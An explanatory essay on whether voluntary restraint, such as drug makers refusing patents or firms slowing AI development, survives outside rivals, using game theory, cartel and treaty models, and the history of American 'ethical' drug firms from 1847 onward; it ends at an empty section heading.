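# Whether voluntary restraint on patents, secrecy and other advantages survives rivals who do not share it

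## What groups give up, and how a rival outside the group can hurt them

According to Gabriel's *Pharmaceutical patenting and the transformation of American medical ethics* (2016), reputable drug manufacturers in the United States refused to patent their products for much of the nineteenth century, and most physicians shunned patented ones. Other sellers flooded the market with remedies that were patented or made from secret formulas. The reputable firms had to compete with rivals who could do everything they did and also use the advantages they had given up.

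In many trades, competitors agree, by custom or by pledge, not to use a lawful advantage. Sooner or later they meet a rival who never agreed, and the outcome depends a good deal on what the members gave up.

A proprietary advantage is a lawful edge that a firm gets by excluding its rivals from something. The best-known form is the patent. *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents, from the United Nations agency for intellectual property (the World Intellectual Property Organization, or WIPO), defines a patent as an exclusive right to a product or process, generally for 20 years from the filing date. In exchange, the owner must disclose the invention fully enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to replicate it.

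WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets defines a trade secret as information that has commercial value because it is secret, is known only to a limited group, and is subject to reasonable steps by its holder to protect it. Unlike a patent, a trade secret can last forever, but its protection is weaker. The law forbids espionage and breach of confidence, but a competitor who works the secret out independently, or buys the product and takes it apart, may use what it learns.

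A restraint norm is a shared rule, not required by law, that members of a group will not use a certain advantage. An insider is a firm or person who accepts the norm. An outsider is a competitor who never accepted it. Defection is an insider's decision to stop following the norm.

The best-measured example is French cuisine. Fauchart and von Hippel (2008), in *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, found that accomplished French chefs do not copy each other's recipes exactly, do not pass on a colleague's secrets without permission, and credit the inventor of a dish, although the law hardly protects recipes. The chefs' norm creates a sort of exclusive right, whereas the drug makers' norm gave one up. But in both cases people forgo a lawful and profitable move, and only their peers or customers enforce the restraint.

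### Why anyone gives up an advantage

The drug makers gave professional ethics as their reason for forgoing patents. The American Medical Association's code of 1847 called it "derogatory to professional character" for a physician to hold a patent on a medicine, and many states licensed only physicians who conformed to the code, as Gabriel wrote in The Conversation. A manufacturer whose customers hold such a view gives up less than it seems to, because a patent would have reduced its sales.

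Reputation with buyers can also be the whole motive. In a book chapter adapted from their article, Fauchart and von Hippel report the views of chefs in restaurants with Michelin distinctions. Of these chefs, 80% strongly agreed that making recipes public attracted customers, and 80% strongly agreed that it raised their reputation. Some chefs also expected help in return. Of 68 who had refused a colleague's request for information, 23 thought that colleague would be less forthcoming in future. Of 68 who had granted one, 22 expected more help later. Most of the others expected no change, usually because the two chefs already traded information on equal terms. Groups that share like this can advance faster than any member would alone, if enough members keep contributing.

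Some industries restrain themselves because they fear that a government will otherwise regulate them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives two examples. It describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, as generally thought more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator with real sanctions backs the nuclear scheme.

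The remaining motive is fear of a danger that would hit everyone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this episode and ask when profit-maximizing firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

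An outsider threatens some of these motives more than others. A chef can keep his reputation even if a stranger copies his dishes, but a firm that behaves well to keep regulators away is more exposed, because one careless outsider may prompt a law that binds careful firms too.

### Three ways an outsider does harm

Free-riding means using what the group shares without contributing or observing the norm. WIPO warns that if a firm leaves an invention unpatented, a large competitor can make the product more cheaply at scale, and a small one can undercut the inventor because it has no research costs to recover. But the inventor can still make and sell the invention, and copying does not always lower the inventor's profits. Mass merchandisers quickly copy high-fashion clothing, which the law does not protect. Fauchart and von Hippel cite an argument by Kal Raustiala and Christopher Sprigman that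 designers may profit from this, because wealthy customers move on to the next dress sooner once everybody can buy last season's.

Enclosure means taking exclusive rights over something the group had left free, or over an improvement to it. It is worse for the insider because an inventor can lose the use of its own invention. The patent goes to whoever files first, so a rival who arrives at the same invention later may patent it, then shut the original inventor out of the market or demand a licensing fee. Some countries let the original inventor continue its prior use, but not go beyond it.

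A group that gives up patents can protect itself cheaply by publishing its inventions, which WIPO calls defensive publication. A published invention becomes part of the existing knowledge against which patent offices judge novelty, so they will refuse later applications for the same thing. A group that gives up both patents and secrecy is therefore safer than one that gives up patents but keeps its inventions secret, because, as WIPO points out, an independent inventor can patent a secret process. Still, publication covers only what it describes. Most patents protect improvements to existing inventions, so an outsider can improve the published version and patent the improvement, leaving the group with the older version.

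An outsider can also harm the group without using anything it has shared. It can spend the higher profits from its own exclusive rights on laboratories, salesmen or lower prices until the insiders cannot keep up. The American drug firms that began to argue for patents in the 1880s said that research needed these profits. They had an interest in saying so, and how much harm outspending does depends on whether they were right. Moving first can give a company the same kind of advantage as a patent. Askell and colleagues note that the first company into a market may secure scarce hardware, data and research talent before its rivals, though they concede that late entrants often do better because they can learn from the first company's spending.

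### Why an outsider is harder to deal with than a defector

In March 2006, members of an online forum for chefs and food enthusiasts noticed that Robin Wickens, a chef in Melbourne, was serving what looked like exact copies of dishes from famous American restaurants. The condemnation lasted five days and spread to the newspapers. Although Wickens had broken no law, he took the photographs of the dishes off his restaurant's website and sent letters of apology to two of the chefs he had copied.

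A chain store is unlikely to write such a letter to a fashion designer. A group can enforce a norm only when it controls something the offender values, such as esteem, information or future work, and Fauchart and von Hippel suppose that mass merchandisers do not see themselves as part of the high-fashion community. Unlike Wickens, who had standing among chefs to lose, the merchandisers have no standing among designers, so designers cannot deter them by threatening to withdraw it.

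Punishment can work quite well inside the group. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak, whose model the chapter summarizes, found that a norm stays stable if members treat each other as loyal until someone transgresses, then punish both the transgressor and anyone who declines to join in the punishment. That arrangement breaks down if too many people transgress at once, and it was not meant to punish outsiders. The 2008 article on the chefs lists four conditions that favour systems built on norms alone. The fourth, quoted in AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Norms-based intellectual property systems*, is that non-members cannot destroy the value of keeping the norm or of the rewards and penalties that enforce it.

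The line between rivals inside the group and rivals outside it is less sharp in practice than in the definitions. Members with very high status often conform less than the rest, as do members with very low status who do not intend to stay. A dominant firm that needs nothing from its peers may be a member in name only, and the group may have no more influence over it than over an outsider. A member's defection also does damage by giving the other members a reason to trust each other less. An outsider's conduct does not do this, because the members already knew that the outsider had not agreed to the restraint.

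### Two small games

Economists often describe these situations with one of two simple games. In both tables below, two firms each decide whether to use an advantage or refrain from using it. The first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B refrains | B takes |
|---|---|---|
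| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A takes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by taking the advantage and 3 by refraining. If B takes it, A gets 1 by taking it too and 0 by refraining. So A does better by taking the advantage whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore take it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained.

In the coordination game, which writers also call a trust game or stag hunt, the temptation is smaller:

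| | B refrains | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A takes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A prefers to refrain if B refrains, and to take the advantage if B takes it. The outcome is stable if both refrain or if both take the advantage, because neither firm then gains by changing course alone. Doubt about what the other will do stops the firms from reaching the better outcome, in which both refrain. With these payoffs, A should refrain only if it thinks the chance that B will refrain is above two in three. A credible promise from B can remove that doubt, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma B would have reason to break the promise. Askell and colleagues rate the stag hunt as the easier problem because anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse.

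If Firm B is an outsider, it will take the advantage whatever A does. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's best reply is still to take it too. In the coordination game, A's best reply changes from refraining to taking, because A now gets 0 if it refrains and 2 if it takes. Trust between insiders does not help against a rival who never made a promise. A will keep refraining only if something raises its payoff from doing so to at least 2, such as customers who will pay more for the goods of a firm that refrains, or a group large enough that the other members' sharing makes up for what the outsider takes.

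Researchers disagree about which of the games describes AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lays out the argument that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. It then disputes that argument because racing raises the risks for the racer and makes the opponent more likely to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, not firms, and find that either game can arise, depending mainly on how bad the states think losing control of the technology would be compared with the prize for winning. They also find a case that neither table above contains, in which a leader that fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway pauses even though the laggard keeps racing, so an outsider that races does not always make the insiders race too.

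### Giving up exclusivity and giving up speed

A firm can give up exclusivity by forgoing patents or secrecy, or it can give up speed or release by delaying a product or slowing its research for safety. These two kinds of restraint can conflict. An AI company that publishes a model's trained parameters gives up exclusivity but helps everyone move faster, including outsiders. If it withholds them because it thinks the model is dangerous, it keeps its exclusivity.

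When an outsider patents what a group left free, the group loses and the outsider gains. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the danger depends only on the capability of the most advanced firm. If an outsider leads, the insiders' restraint therefore does not lower the present risk. But the outsider also stands to lose from a disaster, which gives it a selfish reason to slow down that a drug patent holder does not have.

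Without a danger of that kind, a race may not be a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, and two who both develop safely earn 1. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock: each player prefers the unsafe choice, and both are happy with the result. Once the risk of disaster is included, two safe players expect 59 each over the whole race, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual safety is better when the risk is above about 13%. If one firm put the risk above that figure and another put it below, they would disagree about whether cooperating on safety would benefit them.

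AI systems are also easier to conceal than patent applications. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, so a group can find out who has claimed what. An AI company can keep a capable system internal for some time before anyone outside knows of it. Fudenberg and Koh show that such a delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A group can protect a shared invention cheaply through defensive publication, but a slower firm cannot stop a faster one by publishing.

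For these reasons, whether a patent norm survived rivals outside the group is weak evidence of whether a pledge to slow down would. The point about standing should still carry over, because a group's disapproval affects only those who want something from the group, whatever its members have given up.

### Four outcomes

When an outsider ignores a group's norm of restraint, one of four things can happen. The norm may hold, with insiders still observing it even though the outsider profits. It may survive only among firms whose buyers or peers still reward it, while the rest of the market ignores it. The group may turn it into contract or law, which can bind people who are not swayed by disapproval. A contract binds whoever accepts its terms, and a statute binds everyone in the jurisdiction. Or the norm may collapse, as insiders defect until no one follows it.

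A single norm can pass through several of these over time, so it matters when one looks. Leaders of American medicine tried and failed to get a law against drug patents in 1849. H.K. Mulford, one of the country's largest drug makers, was still refusing to patent in 1921. By the early 1950s, the industry had embraced patents completely.

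## When staying in the group pays

A firm that follows a restraint norm gives up some profit every year and could stop at any time. Economists have two main explanations for why it might continue. Other members might retaliate if it stopped, or membership might be worth more to it than the advantage it gives up, even without retaliation. The threat of retaliation does little to restrain outsiders, who can also greatly change what membership is worth.

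### Retaliation, and whom it reaches

The outcome of the prisoner's dilemma above can change if the same firms meet year after year, because a firm that takes the advantage today may face different behaviour tomorrow. Four quantities decide the matter:

- T, the temptation, is what a firm earns in a year when it takes the advantage and the other refrains (4 in the table).
- R, the reward, is what each earns when both refrain (3).
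- P, the punishment, is what each earns when both take the advantage (1).
- δ, the discount factor, is what a dollar next year is worth to the firm today. It is close to 1 for a patient firm, and lower for one that needs money now or doubts that it will still face the same rivals next year.

Suppose both firms follow what game theorists call the grim strategy: refrain until somebody takes the advantage, then take it every year from then on. A firm that keeps refraining earns R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A firm that breaks the norm earns T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Refraining pays at least as well if

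δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, this threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. Restraint can last if each firm values next year's profit at least a third as much as this year's.

People cooperate more often when this condition is met, but many still defect even though cooperation could last. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled experiments in which 2,415 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. By the seventh repeated game, 49% of players cooperated in the first round if the payoffs met the condition, against 14% if they did not.

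One likely reason is that the condition leaves out S, the payoff to a firm that refrains while the other takes the advantage (0 in the table). In the experiments, cooperation fell as the loss from being the only cooperator grew. If a firm thinks its rival is as likely to take the advantage every year as to play grim, it needs a discount factor of at least (T − R + P − S)/(T − S) to refrain. For the table, this is one half instead of one third. When this stricter condition was met, 56% cooperated, compared with 16% when it was not. Talking beforehand may also matter. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) derives a different threshold for players who can communicate before they choose, and finds that it helps predict their choices in the laboratory.

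This condition applies only to insiders, because it relies on the threat that an offender will lose R and get P. An outsider has never refrained, so it has no R to lose. If it profits from the insiders' restraint, it is already earning T, and the insiders could reduce that to P by taking the advantage themselves. But they would have to abandon their own norm to punish one firm that never promised to keep it. And if the outsider's profits come mostly from its own patents, the punishment may have little effect.

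However, the outsider makes restraint harder for the insiders. If it wins enough customers to cut R from 3 to 2 and leaves T and P unchanged, the insiders need a discount factor of at least two thirds. If R falls to P, no amount of patience can sustain restraint.

Large groups also have trouble making credible threats. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's food and agriculture agency, FAO, the economist Barrett (1995) found that the condition for a simple pollution treaty was one half, however many countries took part. This would imply that every country in the world could cooperate fully, but Barrett doubted it, because after a breach all the countries would do better to forgive and start again than to punish forever. Since they all know this, the threat of endless punishment is not credible.

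In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) therefore adds the requirement that the countries punishing an offender must together prefer punishing it to carrying on as before. In a larger group, the punishers give up cooperation with more partners to hurt one offender. Beyond a certain group size, they would rather overlook the breach, however patient they are.

Barrett also distinguishes breaking an agreement from never joining it. States face pressure under international custom to honour the treaties they sign, but they are not obliged to sign. Even assuming that every signatory complied in full, Barrett found that most countries could do better by staying out.

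### Internal and external stability

A group can also hold together without punishment. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) studied a market in which some firms form a cartel and cut their output to raise the price. The firms outside the cartel sell as much as they like at the higher price, so each earns more than a member does. The economist George Stigler had already remarked that the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

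It might seem to follow that every member should leave. But a member that leaves makes the cartel smaller, and the price falls. It has to compare its present profit with what it would earn outside the smaller cartel, which is less than outsiders earn now. d'Aspremont and colleagues use two tests, which apply to any group:

- A group of k members is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving. What an outsider earns beside a group of k − 1 must be no more than what a member earns in a group of k.
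- The group is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. What a member earns in a group of k + 1 must be no more than what an outsider earns beside a group of k.

A market with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel, meaning one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. One can be found by starting with a single firm and adding others until the next one would not gain by joining or every firm is in. The stable cartel may be very small, though. In an example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, it has three members whether the market has four firms or four hundred. If the market has infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel is stable, because one departure does not move the price.

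### Why stable treaties are small when they would do the most good

Environmental treaties pose a similar problem, because countries benefit from cleaner air even if they did nothing to clean it, and no world government can make them sign. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what treaties could survive on self-interest alone. The report for FAO includes an example with ten identical countries, in which signatories choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group and every other country does what is best for itself.

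| Signatories | Cut by each signatory | A signatory's payoff | An outsider's payoff | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A country outside a three-member treaty gets 6,200 and would get only 5,600 if it joined. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation. A treaty of all ten countries would be far better for everyone, but a country that left it would raise its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600, even though the other nine would then cut less.

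The simpler model in Barrett's 1998 paper makes the reason easier to see. Suppose that cooperating costs a country c and gives every country, itself included, a smaller benefit d. No country then cooperates alone. A group of k countries gains from cooperating only if kd is greater than c, and the stable treaty is the smallest group for which this is true. If one member leaves a group of that size, cooperating is no longer worthwhile for the others, so they stop and the leaver loses everything it gained from the treaty. If one member leaves a larger group, the others carry on, so the leaver saves c and loses only d.

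In a model with 150 countries, each country that cooperates gives up c and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of d. If c is 4 and d is 3, each country would gain 446 if all of them cooperated, but the stable treaty has only two members. If c is 149 and d is 1, all 150 sign, and each gains 1. When c is small relative to d, a few countries are enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so only those few are indispensable and the rest can free-ride.

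The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an apparent exception. Nearly every country has joined it. Barrett argues that the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its cost that each industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. The treaty mainly had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members, and its members could threaten non-members with trade sanctions.

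Later research has mostly looked for ways to enlarge the stable group. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review three decades of this work in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*. The standard models still give stable groups of two to four members, and larger treaties need additions such as payments between countries or a minimum number of ratifications. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long (2021) find in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* that a treaty can also become large, and keep growing, if its members cooperate only in part. But they also find a trade-off between narrow, deep agreements that last and broad, shallow ones that do not.

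These results may not fully apply to firms. Barrett warns that firms, unlike states, can sometimes sign contracts that a court will enforce, and that they may be unable to negotiate openly where the law forbids them to cooperate. But the central difficulty is the same. A firm has little reason to keep observing a norm that would survive its departure, unless members get something that outsiders do not.

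### An illustration with ten firms

In the treaty models, outsiders enjoy all the benefits that members achieve. Firms that give up patents may be in a better position than treaty members, because buyers may reward them and outsiders may be unable to use all of what these firms share.

Ten firms share their improvements and take out no patents. With k insiders and m outsiders, each insider earns

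2k + g − m

Every insider adds 2 to the value of a common pool of know-how, which all insiders use in full. Buyers pay a premium, g, for the goods of a firm that refrains. Each outsider costs each insider 1 in lost sales. An outsider earns

2fk + e

where f is the share of the pool that outsiders can use and e is the value of exclusivity, meaning what a firm makes from patents of its own. An insider who leaves becomes an outsider beside a group of nine.

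| Situation | Insider stays | Insider leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No outsiders; g = 4, f = 0.5, e = 10 | 20 + 4 − 0 = 24 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| Three outsiders enter | 20 + 4 − 3 = 21 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| Their products also cut g to 0 and raise e to 14 | 20 + 0 − 3 = 17 | 9 + 14 = 23 |
| The insiders then close the pool, so f = 0 | 20 + 0 − 3 = 17 | 0 + 14 = 14 |

If outsiders arrived and nothing else changed, leaving would become more profitable than staying only with the sixth outsider. The group breaks up sooner because the entrants also eliminate the premium and raise the value of exclusivity, e, from 10 to 14. Either change would have been enough without the other. With no premium and e still at 10, an insider gets 17 by staying and 19 by leaving. With the premium intact and e at 14, it gets 21 by staying and 23 by leaving. The premium could disappear if the entrants sold something so much better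 that buyers stopped caring who held patents, and e could rise if insiders saw from the entrants' profits what a patent could earn.

Evidence from real cartels is consistent with this. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) conclude that cheating occasionally breaks up cartels, but that entry by new firms and the need to adjust the agreement as conditions change are bigger challenges. Cartels are an imperfect comparison because buyers have no reason to pay extra for the restraint of firms that are overcharging them.

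Once the first insider leaves, the others have more reason to follow, because the gain from leaving rises from 6 with ten insiders to 8 with nine and 10 with eight. After the last insider leaves, all thirteen firms earn 14 each. Before anyone left, each insider earned 17 and each of the three outsiders earned 24, so the collapse that the outsiders set off lowers their own earnings by 10 each and the insiders' by 3.

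Insiders will stay in the pool as long as outsiders can use no more than a sixth of it. Closing the pool also gives outsiders a reason to join. An outsider earns 24 when the pool is half open and 14 when it is closed, and would earn 20 by joining in either case. Researchers on treaties have proposed much the same remedy. In *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco suggest linking an unstable environmental agreement to a stable and profitable one. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* describes a version in which a country that does not protect the environment also loses the benefits of joint research.

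The remedy is awkward for a group committed to openness. Defensive publication guards against enclosure, but it lets outsiders use everything published, which puts f close to 1. With f at 1 and the other starting values unchanged, an insider would earn 24 by staying and 28 by leaving, even before any outsider arrived. To keep its members, a group that publishes everything therefore depends heavily on its premium, or on those members having little use for patents.

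### The tipping point

The tipping point is the number of insiders below which each remaining insider does better by leaving. After the ten insiders close their pool, the tipping point is nine. With nine insiders and four outsiders, an insider gets 14 whether it stays or leaves. With eight insiders and five outsiders, an insider gets 11 by staying and 14 by leaving. The group can therefore survive losing one member for any reason, but not two.

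A group can move closer to its tipping point while its membership stays the same. The three outside entrants raised the tipping point from eight to nine, even before they affected the premium or the value of exclusivity.

Unlike the treaty, which was stable only up to a certain size, the group of firms is stable only once it reaches a certain size. Each new signatory to the treaty leads all the others to cut more, which makes staying outside more attractive. For the firms, restraint costs each member the same regardless of group size, and outsiders get at most half of what a new member adds to the pool, so membership becomes more attractive as the group grows. Such a norm may be hard to start but fairly secure once most firms observe it.

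More patient insiders may stay where those in the table, who look only one step ahead, would leave. In the third situation, leaving pays 23 and staying pays 17. If an insider expects everyone else to follow it out after a year, it expects to earn 23 for that year and 14 from then on. Putting these numbers into the repeated-game condition gives (23 − 17)/(23 − 14), or two thirds. Insiders who value next year's profit at two thirds or more of this year's would therefore stay, even with the pool half open, so the group can hold together if its members believe that one departure would lead to the rest.

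Theorists disagree about how a country should expect the other members to react if it leaves a treaty. According to Grabisch and colleagues, treaties end up with very few members in models where the others stay after one leaves, and include all countries in models where one departure makes the whole treaty collapse. Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis took a position in between, in which a country works out who would follow it before deciding whether to leave.

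### What the example leaves out

Real firms differ in size. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) shows that, in a treaty among unequal countries, a member will stay only if its population is at least half that of all the other members combined. With equal countries, this gives the familiar limit of three members. A small country has more reason to stay out, because joining would oblige it to do much more while the others did only a little more. Similarly, Havell found in a thesis on cartels that the firms most likely to join and leave were small firms in large cartels. Yet cartels with more coming and going had a lower risk of breaking down, so the departure of a marginal member need not start a collapse.

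The example also lets members leave without penalty. A penalty such as the loss of standing among chefs should help a group last. Grabisch and colleagues find that making countries pay to leave a treaty can enlarge the stable group.

In the example, the value of exclusivity, e, does not depend on how many firms hold patents. But if thirteen firms held patents, they might block one another, and each patent might be worth less than it was to the first outsider. The collapse could then stop partway, leaving a smaller group of insiders while most firms patent.

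Models of races between AI developers include the risk of a disaster that would hit every firm, but this example also leaves that risk out. Closing the pool would not protect the insiders from such a disaster.

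## The American drug makers who refused patents, 1847 to the 1920s

In the ten-firm example, a group that gave up patents depended heavily on a premium from its buyers. American drug makers got theirs from physicians. Manufacturers needed physicians' good opinion to get their goods prescribed, which made physicians a gatekeeper, meaning a party whose approval competitors need and who can therefore punish a firm for breaking a norm.

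The American Medical Association (AMA) wrote its 1847 rule for doctors, not manufacturers. The army surgeon John S. Billings quoted the passage in *American Inventions and Discoveries in Medicine, Surgery and Practical Sanitation* (1891). It banned patents and forbade physicians to dispense secret remedies, to certify patent or secret medicines, or to promote their use in any way. The rule left unclear whether prescribing a patented drug counted as promoting it, and doctors were still arguing about that in the 1880s.

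The main offenders were the makers of "patent medicines", most of which had no patent. According to From the Hands of Quacks' review of Gabriel's *Medical Monopoly* (2015), English remedies had supposedly carried a royal patent, and American sellers borrowed the term for products with secret ingredients. A real patent would have forced them to publish the recipe. Billings thought most of these sellers were too shrewd for that, since trademarks, labels and bottle designs cost less to register and didn't reveal the recipe. Some did take out patents. The Patent Office had granted 86 for medicines by 1849, and it granted 540 between 1880 and 1890.

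### A market for firms without patents

Gabriel wrote in The Conversation that the code created the first market for what people now call generic drugs. A handful of companies, including Squibb and Parke-Davis, made standard preparations without patents or secret formulas, and after the Civil War they became the largest drug manufacturers in the country. The trade called them "ethical" firms, and they advertised only to the medical profession.

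The drug makers gave up little at first. In an interview with Points, a blog on the history of alcohol and drugs, Gabriel said that respectable manufacturers almost never patented or trademarked anything before about 1880. They almost always sold familiar goods made to established standards, most of which nobody could have patented. Doctors also saw a manufacturer who introduced new drugs for profit as intruding on their authority over treatment. This attitude discouraged the inventions that a firm might have wanted to patent.

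Refusing patents became more expensive once the ethical firms started inventing drugs. In the 1880s they began selling new drugs before the United States Pharmacopeia, the official list of drug standards, had adopted them. Finding a drug and persuading doctors to try it cost money, and any competitor could copy a drug that had no patent. In terms of the ten-firm example, exclusivity was becoming more valuable for reasons that had little to do with outsiders.

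### How closely doctors kept the rule

Gabriel told Points that a physician could be driven out of the profession for prescribing patented medicines. But according to From the Hands of Quacks, his book also describes many doctors who prescribed popular patented remedies, sometimes because patients demanded them, and others who wrote testimonials for advertisements or patented their own remedies. Billings thought that most doctors considered it discreditable to patent a remedy, but that few would refuse to use a patented instrument when a case called for one. It was easier for doctors to give up patents they would probably never have applied for than instruments they needed to treat a patient.

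In 1881 E. S. Dunster, a doctor from Michigan, proposed a resolution in one section of the AMA that the spirit of the code forbade prescribing any remedy controlled by a patent, copyright or trademark, with two exceptions. A patent on a manufacturing process was acceptable if the owner did not use it to prevent legitimate competition. A trademark was acceptable if the maker also supplied a sworn working formula and a scientific name under which anyone could sell the same product. The section adopted the resolution, and the full meeting referred it to the AMA's Judicial Council.

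Parke-Davis had lobbied for the resolution, according to *A Chapter on Medical Ethics* (1882), an editorial that supported it. The company sold mostly unpatented goods, so it stood to gain if doctors stopped prescribing its rivals' protected ones. A hostile article accused it of winning votes with free cigars and rum, and the journal that printed the article reportedly circulated 60,000 copies of the issue. Many medical journalists believed that makers of patented and trademarked preparations were behind such attacks. The editorial dismissed the bribery charge as an insult to the profession. Whether or not it bribed anyone, Parke-Davis was trying to get the medical profession to punish its competitors, and they evidently thought the threat worth fighting.

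The AMA had trouble keeping advertisements for nostrums, as doctors called secret or proprietary remedies, out of its own journal. The Philadelphia County Medical Society described the dispute in a circular (1895). In 1892 the association unanimously instructed the journal's trustees to respect the code's ban on promoting secret preparations. The trustees then adopted a rule accepting advertisements from makers who gave them the complete formula. They did not publish the formulas, and advertisements for secret remedies such as Antikamnia and Labordine kept appearing. The trustees said the journal would have run a considerable deficit without the income from these advertisements. When a member moved in 1894 that the association disapprove of the policy, the meeting set his motion aside by 86 votes to 83.

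### Drugs that doctors felt they had to use

Billings knew of only four secret remedies that had been really valuable additions to medicine, so a doctor who refused to prescribe secret remedies gave up very little. The synthetic drugs that German companies began to sell in the 1880s were harder to refuse, because doctors found them useful.

Hoechst and Bayer both started as dye makers. Hoechst introduced Antipyrine, a fever drug, in 1884, and Bayer followed with Phenacetin in 1887 and aspirin around 1900. *Technology transfer in the interwar U.S. pharmaceuticals sector* (Godley, Joseph and Hughes, 2018) describes the large German drug firms as typically ten times the size of their American peers, which let them pay for much more ambitious research. By 1913 Germany had about 36% of world drug exports and the United States about 15%, according to *Building the "World's Pharmacy"* (2015). Between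 1896 and 1904, Bayer's net profitability averaged 32.9% on drugs, compared with 17.4% on dyes.

The AMA's rule against holding patents did not bind these firms, because it applied only to physicians and their inventors were chemists. In the United States they could also patent a drug itself, while Germany granted patents only on the process for making it, as the Philadelphia physician H. C. Wood explained in *Nostrums* (1899). A process patent loses most of its value once another chemist finds a different way to make the same substance, whereas a product patent keeps everyone out for the whole term.

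Bayer's patents let it charge Americans more for Phenacetin and aspirin than it could charge in countries that did not grant such patents, Gabriel said in the Points interview. Smugglers soon took advantage of the price gap, and Bayer ran a large campaign against their goods. *Reduction in Price of Antipyrin*, an 1898 notice, reported that the drug's price fell from $1.40 an ounce to as little as 30 cents when the patents on making it expired. The notice accused foreign chemists of extortion.

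Doctors complained about the patents but prescribed the drugs anyway. In 1891 a doctor who signed himself E. Van G. reviewed Hare's *Fever*, an essay on treatment with these compounds. He was amazed at the "docility" with which colleagues welcomed new patented remedies. He wrote that anyone who prescribed Antipyrine or Phenacetin was endorsing a patent medicine, and by the code's logic he was probably right.

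Eight years later Wood told a medical audience in Baltimore that some patented drugs were so valuable that a doctor had to use them "whether he will or not". He proposed that doctors refuse every proprietary mixture but be free to prescribe a patented drug if it was a single chemical substance. This rule would have excluded most nostrums but allowed the German synthetics. Wood also defended the patents themselves, saying he could not see why the chemist who invented Antipyrine deserved less protection than the man who put the eye in the front of the sewing-machine needle.

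### The argument that a patent ends secrecy

While doctors were coming to accept German patents, Francis Stewart, a physician and pharmacist who worked closely with Parke-Davis in the 1880s and 1890s, was trying to make American ones respectable. The profession hated the secrecy of quacks who hid their formulas, and Stewart argued that patents required openness, because an inventor had to publish his formula to get one and anyone could use it when the term ended. Bunk, a site that collects writing on American history, quotes him as saying that "A thing patented was a thing divulged." He added that a temporary monopoly would let manufacturers invest in developing drugs, which would advance medical science.

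Stewart was much less friendly to trademarks, because their owners can renew them forever. If doctors and patients know a drug only by its brand name, the maker keeps much of its monopoly after the patent runs out. Wood had the same worry about Antipyrine. The British pharmacopoeia had named it "phenazone", but he had never heard an American physician use the word. Their worry later proved justified with aspirin. Its patent had expired by 1918, but Bayer still controlled the name.

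Stewart was mostly right about secrecy, since the typical nostrum seller avoided patents precisely because they reveal the recipe. But the AMA had always objected to more than secrecy. Congressman Edwards's *Patent Medicines* (1849), which argued for banning patents on compound medicines, described a profession that rejected exclusive rights as well as secrecy. If only one company may sell a drug, publishing its formula does not help patients who cannot afford it. In his 1894 reply to Stewart, Nathan Smith Davis, an AMA elder, said patenting might be progress but asked whether it was progress towards science and honour or towards "mammon and dishonor". Alexander Zaitchik quotes the reply in an excerpt from his book *Owning the Sun*, published in Literary Hub (2022).

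The physicians who accepted patents tended to be younger ones who already resented the rigid code. Stewart's argument let them do so without giving up the belief that medical knowledge should circulate. It also suited Parke-Davis, which wanted to sell new drugs without losing its standing as an ethical firm. The company's position had only partly changed, since the resolution it had lobbied for in 1881 already allowed some process patents and required a name that competitors could use.

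### Adrenalin, the war and the last refusals

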